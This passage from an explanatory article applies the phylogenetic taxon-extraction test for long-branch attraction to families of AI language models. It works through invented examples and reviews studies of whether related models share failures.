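The test mostly failed to detect long-branch attraction. It missed the range of branch lengths where attraction was strongest, and it indicated attraction in at most 25% of datasets for any combination of branch lengths. Dropping the steps that relied on maximum likelihood raised that maximum to 45%, but many of the additional positive results came from datasets with branches so long that little information about the tree remained. The test also indicated attraction on the second tree, where the long branches did belong together. O'Connor and colleagues advised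 biologists not to use the test.

Their version of the test was unusually strict, however, because it reported attraction only if the tree changed after each of the two removals. In the usual version, a change after either one is enough. In the previous section's example, only removing A exposed the false pair, so the strict version would have missed it. The full procedure also required the maximum likelihood tree to differ from the parsimony tree, and the two suspect branches to be among the longest quarter of branches. These rules must have lowered the detection rate, so 25% is not a fair estimate for every form of the test.

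But the strict rules probably don't explain all the failures. In individual cases of extreme attraction, the researchers usually found that the remaining long branch had joined the short-branched relative of the species they had removed. They suggest that the removal itself caused this by lengthening the relative's branch enough to attract the remaining long one. This risk should be greatest in small trees, where each species removed leaves a larger gap.

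Biologists still use removal as a check, sometimes comparing its effect with a baseline. *FLAVi*, a study of 118 virus genomes, describes removing each of the six longest branches in turn. The resulting trees differed from the originals about as much as the equally good trees from the full data differed from each other, so the long branches did not seem to be distorting the tree.

A correct grouping also doesn't prove that a method has worked. Watanabe, Nakata and Horiike (2025), in *Influence of long-branch bias on phylogenetic analysis*, simulated four-species trees in which the two species with long branches were either distant or close relatives. Methods highly sensitive to long branches inferred the same tree shape in both cases, so they were wrong when the two species were distant relatives and apparently right when they were close ones. The early 18S trees may likewise have joined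 *Polypodium* to Myxozoa partly because both had long branches, even though the two are related.

### More species and better models

In *Is It Better to Add Taxa or Characters to a Difficult Phylogenetic Problem?*, Graybeal (1998) simulated adding species to break up long branches, starting with a four-species tree that misleads parsimony. Bergsten lists the paper among many that found accuracy generally improves as researchers include more species. In *The Road To Cnidaria*, Foox and Siddall (2015) report that genome-scale studies with better sampling of species confirmed that Myxozoa, a group of parasites, are cnidarians. Siddall had helped introduce the extraction test, but this review describes how other methods settled part of the question.

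Adding species was not enough by itself to correct the placement of the Myxozoa. Evans and colleagues analyzed two genes from 126 taxa and still put the Myxozoa next to the bilaterians. Nesnidal and colleagues had fewer than half as many taxa but far more genes, so they could discard the fastest-changing third of the proteins, which were the most likely to mislead them, and still find about 90% support for putting the Myxozoa among the cnidarians.

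For Strepsiptera, the choice of model mattered most. Parsimony analyses never grouped these insects with beetles, even though they used the same 36 species and protein data as the statistical models. The additional beetles helped with the narrower question of whether Strepsiptera evolved from within the beetles, making it possible to show that they are instead relatives of the beetles as a whole.

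Adding a different kind of data can also help. When Bergsten added 21 anatomical traits to his 16,397 DNA positions, the mouse and rat grouped with the other rodents again. Anatomy is not always reliable, though, as with the balancing organs of Strepsiptera.

Checking is still necessary when the analysis uses a sophisticated model. Bergsten also reanalysed gall wasps, using a detailed statistical model on DNA and anatomy together. With the outgroup included, the model gave a probability of 100% to a division that separated three long-branched genera from other wasps that make galls on woody plants. When the outgroup was removed, it gave 100% to a division that put the three genera on the same side as those other wasps. The two divisions contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, and analysing the full dataset alone did not reveal the conflict.

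## How would the test be run on two AI models?

The extraction test needs only a table of traits, so a researcher could run it on AI models by recording which models fail which questions. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies either build trees from models' outputs, as *LLM DNA* (2025) does, or leave models out for other reasons. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) leaves out each model in turn to see whether its closest match belongs to the same family. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) rescored 105 models with each model's relatives excluded from the comparison. Neither removed one of two suspect models and rebuilt a tree to see where the other moved, so the worked examples below use invented models and failures.

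### The procedure

Suppose two models, A and B, share a surprising number of failures, and a researcher wants to know whether to trust a tree that groups them together.

1. Choose the failure items without looking at how A and B do on them.
2. Choose a panel of at least five models. Besides A and B, it should include a known relative of each and at least one model from an unrelated base.
3. Put every item to every model several times, under the same settings, and record whether the model fails.
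4. Build a tree from the whole table and note where A and B are.
5. Remove B, rebuild the tree and see where A goes.
6. Put B back, remove A, rebuild the tree and see where B goes.
7. Remove each of the other models in turn, to see how much the tree changes when neither suspect is missing.

The first step matters because a researcher who collects questions that A and B both get wrong will get a tree that groups A with B, regardless of the models' history.

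As with species, parsimony can only use items that at least two models fail and at least two pass. *Including autapomorphies is important for paleontological tip-dating with clocklike data* (2018) points out that biologists often leave traits found in a single species out of their tables for this reason. Here it is better to keep failures found in a single model, because a failure that only A has may turn out to be shared when another model joins the panel. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, similarly look for prompts on which the models' answers differ moderately, since a prompt that every model completes in the same way does not help distinguish them.

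If two models both pass a question, that is weak evidence that they are related, since there may be only one way to be right. But unrooted parsimony treats a shared pass the same as a shared failure. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem a little if the researcher scores a particular wrong option, such as "chose C", instead of any wrong answer, so that two models match on a failure only if they choose the same wrong answer.

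It also helps to include several kinds of failure, such as arithmetic slips and giving in to a user who is wrong. Bergsten recommends building separate trees from different parts of the data to find the source of a conflict. If A and B group together only in the tree built from one kind of failure, similar training on that behaviour becomes a more likely explanation.

Settings can change the scores. Parikh asked each model for one-word answers to simple prompts, usually eight times per prompt. Of the 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Parikh also requested the least random answers from all 105 models, but for 47 of them the request did not change how much their answers varied. A researcher who tested A with reasoning and B without it might mistake the setting's effect for a difference between the models.

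Before comparing two trees, the researcher deletes the missing model from the full tree as well, as biologists do for the taxon influence index.

### Why five models is the minimum

As with species, the test needs at least five models. Removing B from a panel of four leaves three models, which can form only one unrooted tree. With five, removing B leaves four models and three possible trees. Spiro's forecasting study compared only three models, so its data could not be used for the test.

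Four species are enough if the researcher measures branch lengths as well as the shape of the tree. *Maximum Likelihood Inference of Small Trees in the Presence of Long Branches* simulated four species and compared trees of three with the tree of all four. The shape of a three-species tree can't change, but the point where the third species attaches to the line between the other two can. This version of the test would show whether B's presence shifts A's attachment point, but not whether A would group with a different model without B.

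The number of possible trees grows quickly. With five models there are 15, as Eickmeyer and Yoshida (2009), in *The Geometry of the Neighbor-Joining Algorithm for Small Trees*, explain. Any of the five can be the one left unpaired, and the remaining four can form two pairs in three ways. For $n$ models, Cueto and Matsen (2010), in *Polyhedral geometry of Phylogenetic Rogue Taxa*, give the formula

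$$(2n-5)!! = (2n-5)\times(2n-7)\times\cdots\times 3\times 1$$

There are 105 possible trees for six models, just over two million for ten, and about $2\times10^{20}$ for 20. A program can't score every tree for 20 models, so it has to search for good ones.

The panel needs at least five models for one to be able to change position in the tree after another is removed. A larger panel would be safer, because removing a member of a small tree can create a new long branch. O'Connor and colleagues suspected that this had happened with their six species.

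### Why the test needs a tree

The test needs a measure that depends on the whole panel, such as a tree, because removing a third model can't change a direct comparison between A and B. If A and B disagree on 6 of 13 items, they disagree on those 6 with or without another model in the panel. The correlation between their errors also stays the same, as does the similarity score in PhyloLM, which uses only the two models' answers.

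Neighbour-joining, a common way to build a tree from distances, shows how this works. For each pair of models $a$ and $b$, it calculates

$$q_{a,b} = (n-2)\,d_{a,b} - \sum_k d_{a,k} - \sum_k d_{b,k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_{a,b}$ is the distance between $a$ and $b$. Each sum is one model's total distance to all the others. The method joins the pair with the lowest $q$, replaces it with a single point, recalculates the distances and repeats. Because of the two sums, a pair has a low $q$ if its members are close to each other but far from the others.

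Suppose models A and B share five failures; A, B and C share two; A and C share two; and B and D share four. A fifth model, E, has none of these failures. The distance between two models is the number of items on which they differ.

| Panel | Distance from A to B | $q$ for A and B | $q$ for A and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 3×6 − 33 − 35 = −50 | 3×5 − 33 − 28 = −46 | A joins B |
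| Without E | 6 | 2×6 − 24 − 24 = −36 | 2×5 − 24 − 24 = −38 | A joins C |

E differs from A on 9 items and from B on 11, but from C and D on only 4 each, so including it makes A and B look like an unusual pair. Without E, A joins C and B joins D, although A and B are as similar as before. The parsimony result changes in the same way. With E, the tree that joins A and B is shorter than the alternative (19 steps against 20), and without E it is longer (19 against 18).

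A failure that only one model has doesn't affect neighbour-joining either. It adds one to that model's distance from every other model, which lowers every $q$ in the table by the same amount.

A third model can have an extreme effect on how the others are grouped. Cueto and Matsen proved that under balanced minimum evolution, a method that neighbour-joining approximates, one can construct an extra taxon for any table of distances that breaks up every grouping among the original taxa. A real model is unlikely to be that disruptive, but this is why step 7 is worth doing.

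### Two models that converged

Suppose A and X1 share one base model, B and Y1 share another, and Z has a third. Suppose also that similar post-training gave A and B the same eight failures.

| Number of failures | X1 | A | Y1 | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| 3 | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| 8 | passes | fails | passes | fails | passes |

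A tree that joins A and B needs one switch between pass and fail for each of their eight shared failures and two for each of the other six, for a total of 20. The true tree needs two for each of the eight and one for each of the six, for a total of 22.

| Models in the table | Tree | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| All five | A with B | 20 |
| All five | A with X1, B with Y1 | 22 |
| B removed | A with X1 | 14 |
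| B removed | A with Y1 or Z | 17 |
| A removed | B with Y1 | 14 |
| A removed | B with X1 or Z | 17 |

Parsimony therefore picks the wrong tree when all five models are present. Once B is removed, A is the only model with the eight failures, so they need eight steps on any tree. Only the three items A shares with X1 can still determine where A goes. The same happens to B when A is removed.

Three trees tie at 20 steps because the table doesn't show where the A–B pair belongs among the other models. As in the five-species example, whether one suspect or both appear to move depends on which tied tree the program reports, so the researcher has to try both removals.

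The original grouping is also weakly supported. If the researcher bootstrapped the 14 items, the tree joining A and B would be the shortest in about 61% of the samples and would tie with the true tree in another 18%. A real study would need many more items for a move like this to be good evidence.

The test correctly shows that A and B don't belong together in this example, but it doesn't show how they came to share the eight failures. If B's developer had trained it on A's answers, B could have learned all eight from them, and the table would be the same.

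### Two models with the same base

Now suppose that A, B and X1 share a base model, while Y1 and Z have different ones. A, B and X1 share six failures, and A and B share eight more that X1 lacks.

| Number of failures | X1 | A | B | Y1 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| 8 | passes | fails | fails | passes | passes |

The shortest tree joins A and B and puts X1 next to them.

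| Models in the table | Shortest tree | Steps | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | A with B, X1 beside them | 14 | 20 |
| B removed | A with X1 | 14 | 20 |
| A removed | B with X1 | 14 | 20 |

Neither model moves, so the test supports the tree. In this case it is right, since all three models do have the same base.

But the origin of the eight extra failures is still unknown. The base model may have had them, and X1's post-training may have removed them. A and B may have developed them separately. A and B may also have shared a round of supervised fine-tuning that X1 skipped, as Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct share one. Or one may have learned them from the other's outputs. All four histories produce the same table, so the test gives the same result for each.

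The tree can make this worse by including an ancestor that never existed. It gives A and B a common ancestor that X1 doesn't have, so each of the eight failures needs only one change and looks inherited from that ancestor. If all three models came directly from the base, each failure needs two changes, and parsimony can't determine whether the base acquired it and X1 lost it, or A and B each acquired it.

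Testing the base model could help if it is available. If the base model fails the eight items in the same way, inheritance becomes much more likely, though a pass wouldn't rule out a hidden disposition to fail them.

### A third model that hides the mistake

Suppose A and X1 share a base model, while B, Q and Z each have their own. A, B and Q share five failures because they went through similar post-training, which also gave A and B three more in common. A and X1 share three failures inherited from their base.

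| Number of failures | X1 | A | B | Q | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| 3 | passes | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| 5 | passes | fails | fails | fails | passes |

The full tree joins A and B, puts Q next to them, and pairs X1 with Z. X1 and Z have no failures in common and are paired only because both passed the five items that the others failed.

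| Models in the table | Shortest tree | Steps | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | A with B, Q beside them | 14 | 17 |
| A removed | B with Q | 11 | 16 |
| B removed | A with Q | 14 | 16 (A with X1) |

When A is removed, B joins Q. When B is removed, A also joins Q, because A shares five failures with Q and only three with X1. Q was already next to the A–B pair in the full tree, so neither model has moved and the test fails to detect that the pair is false. A long third branch can keep the test from detecting a false pair of species in the same way.

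Removing Q as well as B would solve the problem, but it would leave only X1, A and Z, and three models can form only one tree. If the panel had a sixth model, W, that passed all eleven items, the researcher could remove both B and Q, and A would group with X1 again, in a tree that takes 11 steps compared with 14 for the competing tree. So five models are enough to run the test but may be too few to correct it.

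The researcher would also need a reason to suspect Q, such as A and B both ending up next to it although no records connect it to either. Bergsten describes another check, which is to replace the outgroup with artificial species whose traits are random, since these tend to attach to the longest branch. A dummy model that fails items at random would be easy to add to the table and would help show which real model attracts others regardless of history.

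B also has no relatives in the panel, so it has no correct place to return to. Adding a model that shares B's base and some of its inherited failures would give it one.

### What each result would mean

| Result | What a researcher can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are already apart in the full tree | There is no suspect pair to test | How they came to share failures |
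| A or B moves, and removing other models doesn't move it | The pairing depended on both being present, so their shared failures probably didn't all come from a common base | Whether the failures were convergent or borrowed, and whether a third model was also involved |
| A or B moves, but also moves when other models leave | The tree is unstable | Whether A and B belong together |
| Neither moves, and both stay with a documented relative | Attraction between A and B doesn't explain their position | Which of their shared failures they inherited |
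| Neither moves, and both stay with a model that has no known link to them | That model may be holding both in the wrong place | Whether they would move in a larger panel |
| Several trees tie after a removal | There are too few informative items, or too few relatives in the panel | Where the remaining model belongs |

### Using failures to explain failures

Building a tree from shared failures and then using it to explain those failures is somewhat circular. In *Including the characters of interest during tree reconstruction*, de Queiroz (1996) discusses the same problem in biology, where researchers may have used the trait they are studying to help build the tree.

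In the convergence example, the full tree joins A and B because they share eight failures, which count as evidence of relationship under parsimony. Each of the eight needs only one change on that tree, so they look inherited. But they look that way only because the same failures were used to join A and B.

An obvious remedy is to leave out the suspect failures. The remaining six group A with X1 and B with Y1, because that tree needs only 6 changes to explain them, while the tree that joins A and B needs 12. On the new tree, each of the eight suspect failures needs two changes, which suggests that A and B acquired them separately. The researcher reaches the right answer without removing any models. This approach also works in the example with Q. After the researcher drops all eight failures that A and B share, the remaining three group A with X1, but they don't show where B belongs.

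Leaving out shared failures has its own bias, however, because deleting everything two models have in common makes them look unrelated. In the example where A and B do have the same base, they share all 14 failures, so no failures would be left to build a tree from. The extraction test keeps those failures but still checks the tree against the data that produced it, so it reduces the circularity without removing it.

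It is better to work out how the models are related from evidence other than their failures. If their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, researchers can compare them. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) recovers family trees this way. In one check, the researchers fine-tuned three image models from the same parent, changing only the random seed. Each model's weights were closer to the parent's than to its siblings', so the method recovered the correct tree. This is encouraging because similar training on the same base is one of the cases most likely to confuse a tree built from behaviour. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models, so outsiders can't use this method on them.

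Another option is to build the tree from answers to harmless prompts unrelated to the failures under study. This also works for closed models. It avoids using the same items twice, but similar post-training may have made the harmless answers more alike too.

### When the relationship is already known

A developer's records can make the tree unnecessary. The link between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct is documented, and no pattern of failures could overturn it. If a tree joined Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.2, it would be sensible to conclude that the tree was wrong.

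The researcher can then place each failure on the documented tree. In the convergence example, the records would show that A and B have different bases, so the eight shared failures were probably not inherited from either base. They could still come from convergence, borrowing, web text that both developers used, or the difficulty of the questions. In the example with a common base, the records would confirm a relationship the test had already supported, but they wouldn't clarify where the eight extra failures came from.

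The extraction test is therefore most useful when there are no records, as with text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3. Even for these two models it might add little, because they have so many matching errors that whichever one the researcher kept would probably go to the same place on the tree.

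## Do related models share more failures than unrelated ones?

Related models usually share more failures than unrelated ones, but the gap is often small because unrelated models also share many failures. Researchers can recover much of a model's family tree from its answers alone, which is useful when a company publishes no records. But the same methods sometimes group models that don't share a base model.

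### Recovering a family tree from answers

PhyloLM, the method that Yax and colleagues developed, borrows a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. A gene can come in several variants, called alleles, and two populations are probably close relatives if the same alleles are common in both. In PhyloLM each model is a population, each prompt is a gene, and each token the model might produce next is an allele. The researchers cut off lines of mathematics or code partway through, had every model continue each line 32 times, and counted how often each continuation appeared. They then calculated the similarity of two models with Nei's formula:

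$$S(P_1,P_2)=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_2(a\mid g)^2\right)}}$$

Here $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the share of the first model's answers to prompt $g$ that consist of token $a$. The numerator is large when both models often answer with the same tokens, and the denominator scales the result so that identical models score 1. The distance between the models is $D=-\log S$, which is 0 for identical models and grows as their answers diverge.

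Suppose there is only one prompt. One model continues it with "the" 75% of the time and "a" 25% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Then $S$ is 0.375 divided by 0.625, or 0.6, and $D$ is about 0.51.

Models also split text into tokens differently. "Biden" may be one token in one model and two in another, so PhyloLM compares the first four characters of the continuation when the tokens don't correspond.

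Yax and colleagues checked the method on five Mistral-family models whose makers had disclosed how they built them. With mathematics prompts, neighbour-joining recovered the documented tree. With code prompts, the tree had the right shape but the wrong root. The test was small, since five models allow only 15 possible unrooted trees.

The researchers then ran PhyloLM on 111 open and 45 closed models, and it grouped most of them by family. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups. The closed models were harder to compare because chat services usually add their own text to a prompt. Yax and colleagues thought that only 14 of the 45 avoided this problem. Neighbour-joining also places every model at a tip of the tree, even one like Mistral 7B that is the ancestor of others in the panel.

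PhyloLM placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together on its tree, although these families do not share a base model. Their developers each trained on a version of Common Crawl, so similar training text may have made the models look related.

PhyloLM distances reflect ability as well as descent. Yax and colleagues used them to predict each model family's benchmark scores from the scores of all the other families, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average. Two capable models with different bases may therefore look more closely related than they are.

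### When similar training looks like kinship

*LLM DNA* compares whole answers to 600 prompts from 305 models, which came from 153 organisations. Another model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The paper joins each model's lists end to end and compresses the result to 128 numbers, which it calls the model's DNA. The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their DNA.

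The researchers took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, which they assumed were unrelated. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the pairs to tell the two groups apart and tested it on the rest, about 33 pairs, repeating this five times. The best version was right 93% of the time, compared with 74% for PhyloLM and 59% for guessing that models from the same organisation are related.

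The method worked slightly better still when the prompts were strings of random words. Related models therefore seem to resemble each other well beyond the questions they get wrong, so it may be possible to build a family tree without using the failures under study.

But the test was fairly easy, because two models picked at random from 305 will usually differ in developer, size and training. The classifier rarely had to distinguish relatives from unrelated models with similar post-training. When the researchers used only models that split text the same way as Alibaba's Qwen2, accuracy fell to between 83% and 87%. Answering "related" every time would have scored nearly 70% on those pairs, because most of them were related.

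An appendix to *LLM DNA* lists 15 pairs of models that the classifier labeled as related but that aren't recorded as related on Hugging Face, and presents them as undocumented relationships. This is reasonable for most of the pairs, since both models belong to the Qwen family. But one pair joins a small Qwen3 derivative to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another joins the same derivative to Meta's Llama 3, and a third joins a Falcon model to a Qwen one. The companies pretrained these bases separately, so a common base model is very unlikely. The models might have been trained on similar text or on each other's outputs, or the classifier might have been wrong.

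Models also group strongly by post-training. On the map of all 305 models, Llama base models form one cluster and Llama chat models another. In the appendix's tree, the base version of Llama 2 7B appears next to base models from EleutherAI, while the chat version made from it appears next to Google's Gemma chat models. Neighbours on a drawn tree aren't always close relatives, because the branches can be rotated without changing the tree. Even so, these positions are what we would expect if training models to act as assistants made models from different companies more alike.

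### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

These methods compare all answers, but Kim and colleagues looked only at errors. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair raised that rate with the other features held constant.

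| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Match rate if wrong picks were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average match rate | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

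The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate on both leaderboards.

Models from the same company matched more often, but on HELM the effect of accuracy was about six times as large. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

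A model's company is a poor guide to its ancestry, however. In the *LLM DNA* test, only about a third of the documented relatives came from the same organisation, because so many people fine-tune other companies' models. Architecture is probably a better guide, because many open models with the same architecture also share a base model. But developers can train separate base models with the same architecture, so the 7.6 points may not all come from inheritance.

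Kim and colleagues conclude that models are converging in their errors as they improve, but the questions themselves could also explain the effect of accuracy. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so most of its errors will be on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Two strong models would often choose the same option on those questions even if they had nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in how hard the questions are or how attractive the wrong answers are.

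### What counts as chance

The random rate of one third applies when the three wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose that 75% of wrong answers go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the last. Two models that choose independently will then match 59.5% of the time, almost exactly the average on HELM. So the gap between 60% and one third doesn't show that the models share any history.

Models may also prefer certain positions, such as option C. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by shuffling the wrong answers to estimate how often they would match by chance, while keeping the number of times each model chose each letter. It applied the method to GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 hard science questions. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models missed, too few for a statistically significant result. On at least one question, the answer key listed B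 and all four models in the study chose D, so the key may have been wrong. Shuffling also can't correct for a wrong option that is tempting because of its content.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate how tempting the wrong answers are from the rest of the panel. For each pair among 38 models, they take all the cases where at least one model is wrong and calculate $C$, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. They compare it with the share expected by chance:

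$$C_{\text{exp}}=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}\,\bar h,\qquad \kappa=\frac{C-C_{\text{exp}}}{1-C_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' error rates, and the fraction containing them is the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. The term $\bar h$ is the average probability that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. A $\kappa$ of zero means the pair shares no more wrong answers than expected.

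For example, suppose each model is wrong 30% of the time and $C$ is 20%. If wrong answers from the other models match 60% of the time, chance accounts for 10.6% and $\kappa$ is 0.11. Using one third for $\bar h$ instead would lower the chance figure to 5.9% and raise $\kappa$ to 0.15.

This baseline is better, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so $\kappa$ will still be high for unrelated models that fail on the same hard questions. And if the panel contains many relatives of the pair, their inherited errors will raise $\bar h$ and make the pair's own inheritance look like chance. The most useful comparison is therefore between related and unrelated pairs on the same questions.

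Tieman and Markou used $\kappa$ to test whether models that write differently also fail differently. They measured differences in writing by how well two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together. After controlling for meaning and ability, pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the average correlation was only −0.22. They note that a model's weights, post-training and prompting could all affect the writing measure, so it doesn't isolate common ancestry.

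### Models with the same family name

Several recent studies compare models within a family, such as Qwen or Llama, with models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With another type, the averages were 0.42 and 0.35.

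Whether two models came from the same family made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. The rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with the first type of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with the second, where unrelated models did slightly worse. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint failures, so reducing it by 0.1 would lower the rate by about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, with rates from 0.5% to 29%.

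Other studies find no family effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models make rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than the rest. The study lists similar training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes of the correlation. Mistakes in the key probably weren't the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

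In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a Gemma model than those of a smaller Qwen model. The researchers had expected a model from another family to err more independently.

These results are weaker evidence against inherited failure than they seem. Developers usually pretrain models of different sizes separately, so two Qwen models may share a name and similar training data but not a base model. A comparison between families mixes such pairs with models that do descend from the same base, and could easily hide a larger effect among those descendants.

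### Rare answers in the One-Word Census

A match on an unusual answer should be better evidence of a relationship than a match on a common one. Parikh's One-Word Census gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and recorded the words they chose. Any tree is a correct answer, so the census doesn't measure failures, but its results show how much models in the same family resemble each other in their choices.

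Common answers are nearly useless for testing whether related models share more failures, because models so often agree on them. When asked for a tree, models answered "oak" 95% of the time, and in 28 of the 96 categories one word made up at least 80% of the answers. Even models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree with each other. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.

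Parikh therefore ignored matches on the most common answer and gave more weight to matches on rarer answers. A match on a word that made up one-eighth of all answers counted for three points, and a match on one that made up a sixty-fourth counted for six. On this measure, pairs of models from the same family scored 6.01 points higher on average than pairs from different families.

Some of that excess could arise even if relatives don't favor the same specific words, because two models that both tend to give unusual answers will sometimes choose the same one. Parikh estimated this effect by replacing each answer with a random one of similar popularity. The excess fell to 2.66, and none of 1,000 repetitions came close to the observed excess. So a little over half of the excess comes from relatives choosing the same specific words.

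Looking at each model's closest match gives a similar result. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the panel, 56 were closest to a relative, compared with about 43 when Parikh replaced the words. This is strong evidence of family resemblance across the panel, but the other 37 models were closest to a model from a different family.

Training after the base can also make closely related models answer very differently. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same pretrained base, but their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7.

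### Why a family pattern may not show in two models

Parikh also tested all 5,460 pairs to see whether any two models shared more rare answers than expected. In the first test, 259 pairs did. But models that often avoid the most common answer have more chances to match on rare ones, so Parikh repeated the test with an adjustment for this. The second test found 515 pairs, with members of the same family at the top of the list.

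Models also differ in how rare their answers are when they don't give the most common one. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.5 usually gave the second or third most common answer, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 usually gave a much rarer one. After Parikh also accounted for this, none of the 5,460 pairs stood out.

Related models share slightly more rare answers on average than unrelated ones. This difference is clear across hundreds of pairs, but a single pair shares too few rare answers over 96 prompts for the test to detect much. Two models that share rare answers aren't necessarily related, just as two men of the same height usually aren't brothers, even though brothers tend to be similar in height.

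Testing so many pairs also requires a very strict standard. A single pair stands out on its own only if chance would produce such unusual matches about once in 109,000 tries. A researcher who chose two models in advance could use a much looser standard, such as one in 20. That looser standard wouldn't be valid if the researcher chose the pair because its answers looked alike, as people who notice a shared failure generally do.

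Testing models on more questions would make it easier to tell whether a particular pair is related. Text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 share roughly 3,100 errors on HELM, enough to stand out among the 2,485 pairs even after any correction for the number of pairs. When two models share a few dozen failures, a family average is weak evidence of whether they are related, and even weaker evidence of where any one failure came from.

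### Removing a whole family from the comparison

The census includes its own removal test, in which Parikh scored each model on how unusual its answers were compared with those of all the other models. The scores are in bits, and each extra bit means the answers were, on average, half as common among the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4.

A model with many relatives in the panel might look conventional only because those relatives give the same answers. Parikh therefore scored every model again after removing its whole family from the comparison. The ranking hardly changed, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.993. The effect was largest among the 16 GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 0.16 bits, and it moved from 25th to 17th most unusual.

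This shows that the ranking is robust, but it is very weak evidence about ancestry. Suppose all 16 GPT models always gave the same answer to one prompt and no other model ever gave it. Removing the family would raise the score for that answer from about 2.8 bits to 9.5, but each GPT model's average score over the 96 prompts would rise by only 0.07 bits. Two or three such answers would produce an increase about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so relatives could share several distinctive habits without much effect on the ranking.

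The ranking also doesn't show which models are related. DeepSeek's v3.2 is third and v3-0324 is 44th, although they share a base model, while unrelated models from Anthropic, Google and xAI rank close together at the conventional end. If related models did share unusual answers, removing the family would have the same effect whether they inherited those answers or acquired them through similar post-training. Parikh's evidence from models saved partway through training suggests that supervised fine-tuning moves models furthest towards the common answers.

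### Three companies with similar forecasting errors

Spiro found strongly correlated forecasting errors among models with separate bases. For each of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, he subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each model's forecast. The correlation between these errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

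The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. He compares it with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research.

But part of the correlation is built into the measure, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors more alike. Suppose two forecasters toss separate coins to decide whether to say 20% or 60%. If 40% of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86, even though their forecasts are independent. The models' forecasts are much better informed than coin tosses, so the correlation expected by chance would be different for them, but it wouldn't be zero. Comparing their forecasts separately for events that did and didn't happen would remove the problem.

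If the models do share more than this, another of Spiro's results is weak evidence that overlapping web text is the cause. Before ChatGPT launched, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across subject categories. The models may have learned this tendency from what people had written. But there were only five categories, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of questions that closed after the launch. All three companies train on web text and human ratings and use similar architectures, so comparing their models can't show which of these matters.

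## What can retraining show that removing a model cannot?

Removing a model from a table of failures and rebuilding the tree only reanalyses existing results, since the other models' answers don't change. Retraining changes a possible cause of the failures and produces a new model that must be tested. If a developer suspects that certain examples taught a model to fail, it can retrain the model without them and see whether it still fails in the same way.

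Retraining can distinguish histories that removing a model cannot. In one of the earlier worked examples, A, B and X1 had the same base, and A and B shared eight failures that X1 lacked. Four histories fitted that table equally well, but they imply different results from retraining.

| History of the eight failures | Change in training that should get rid of them |
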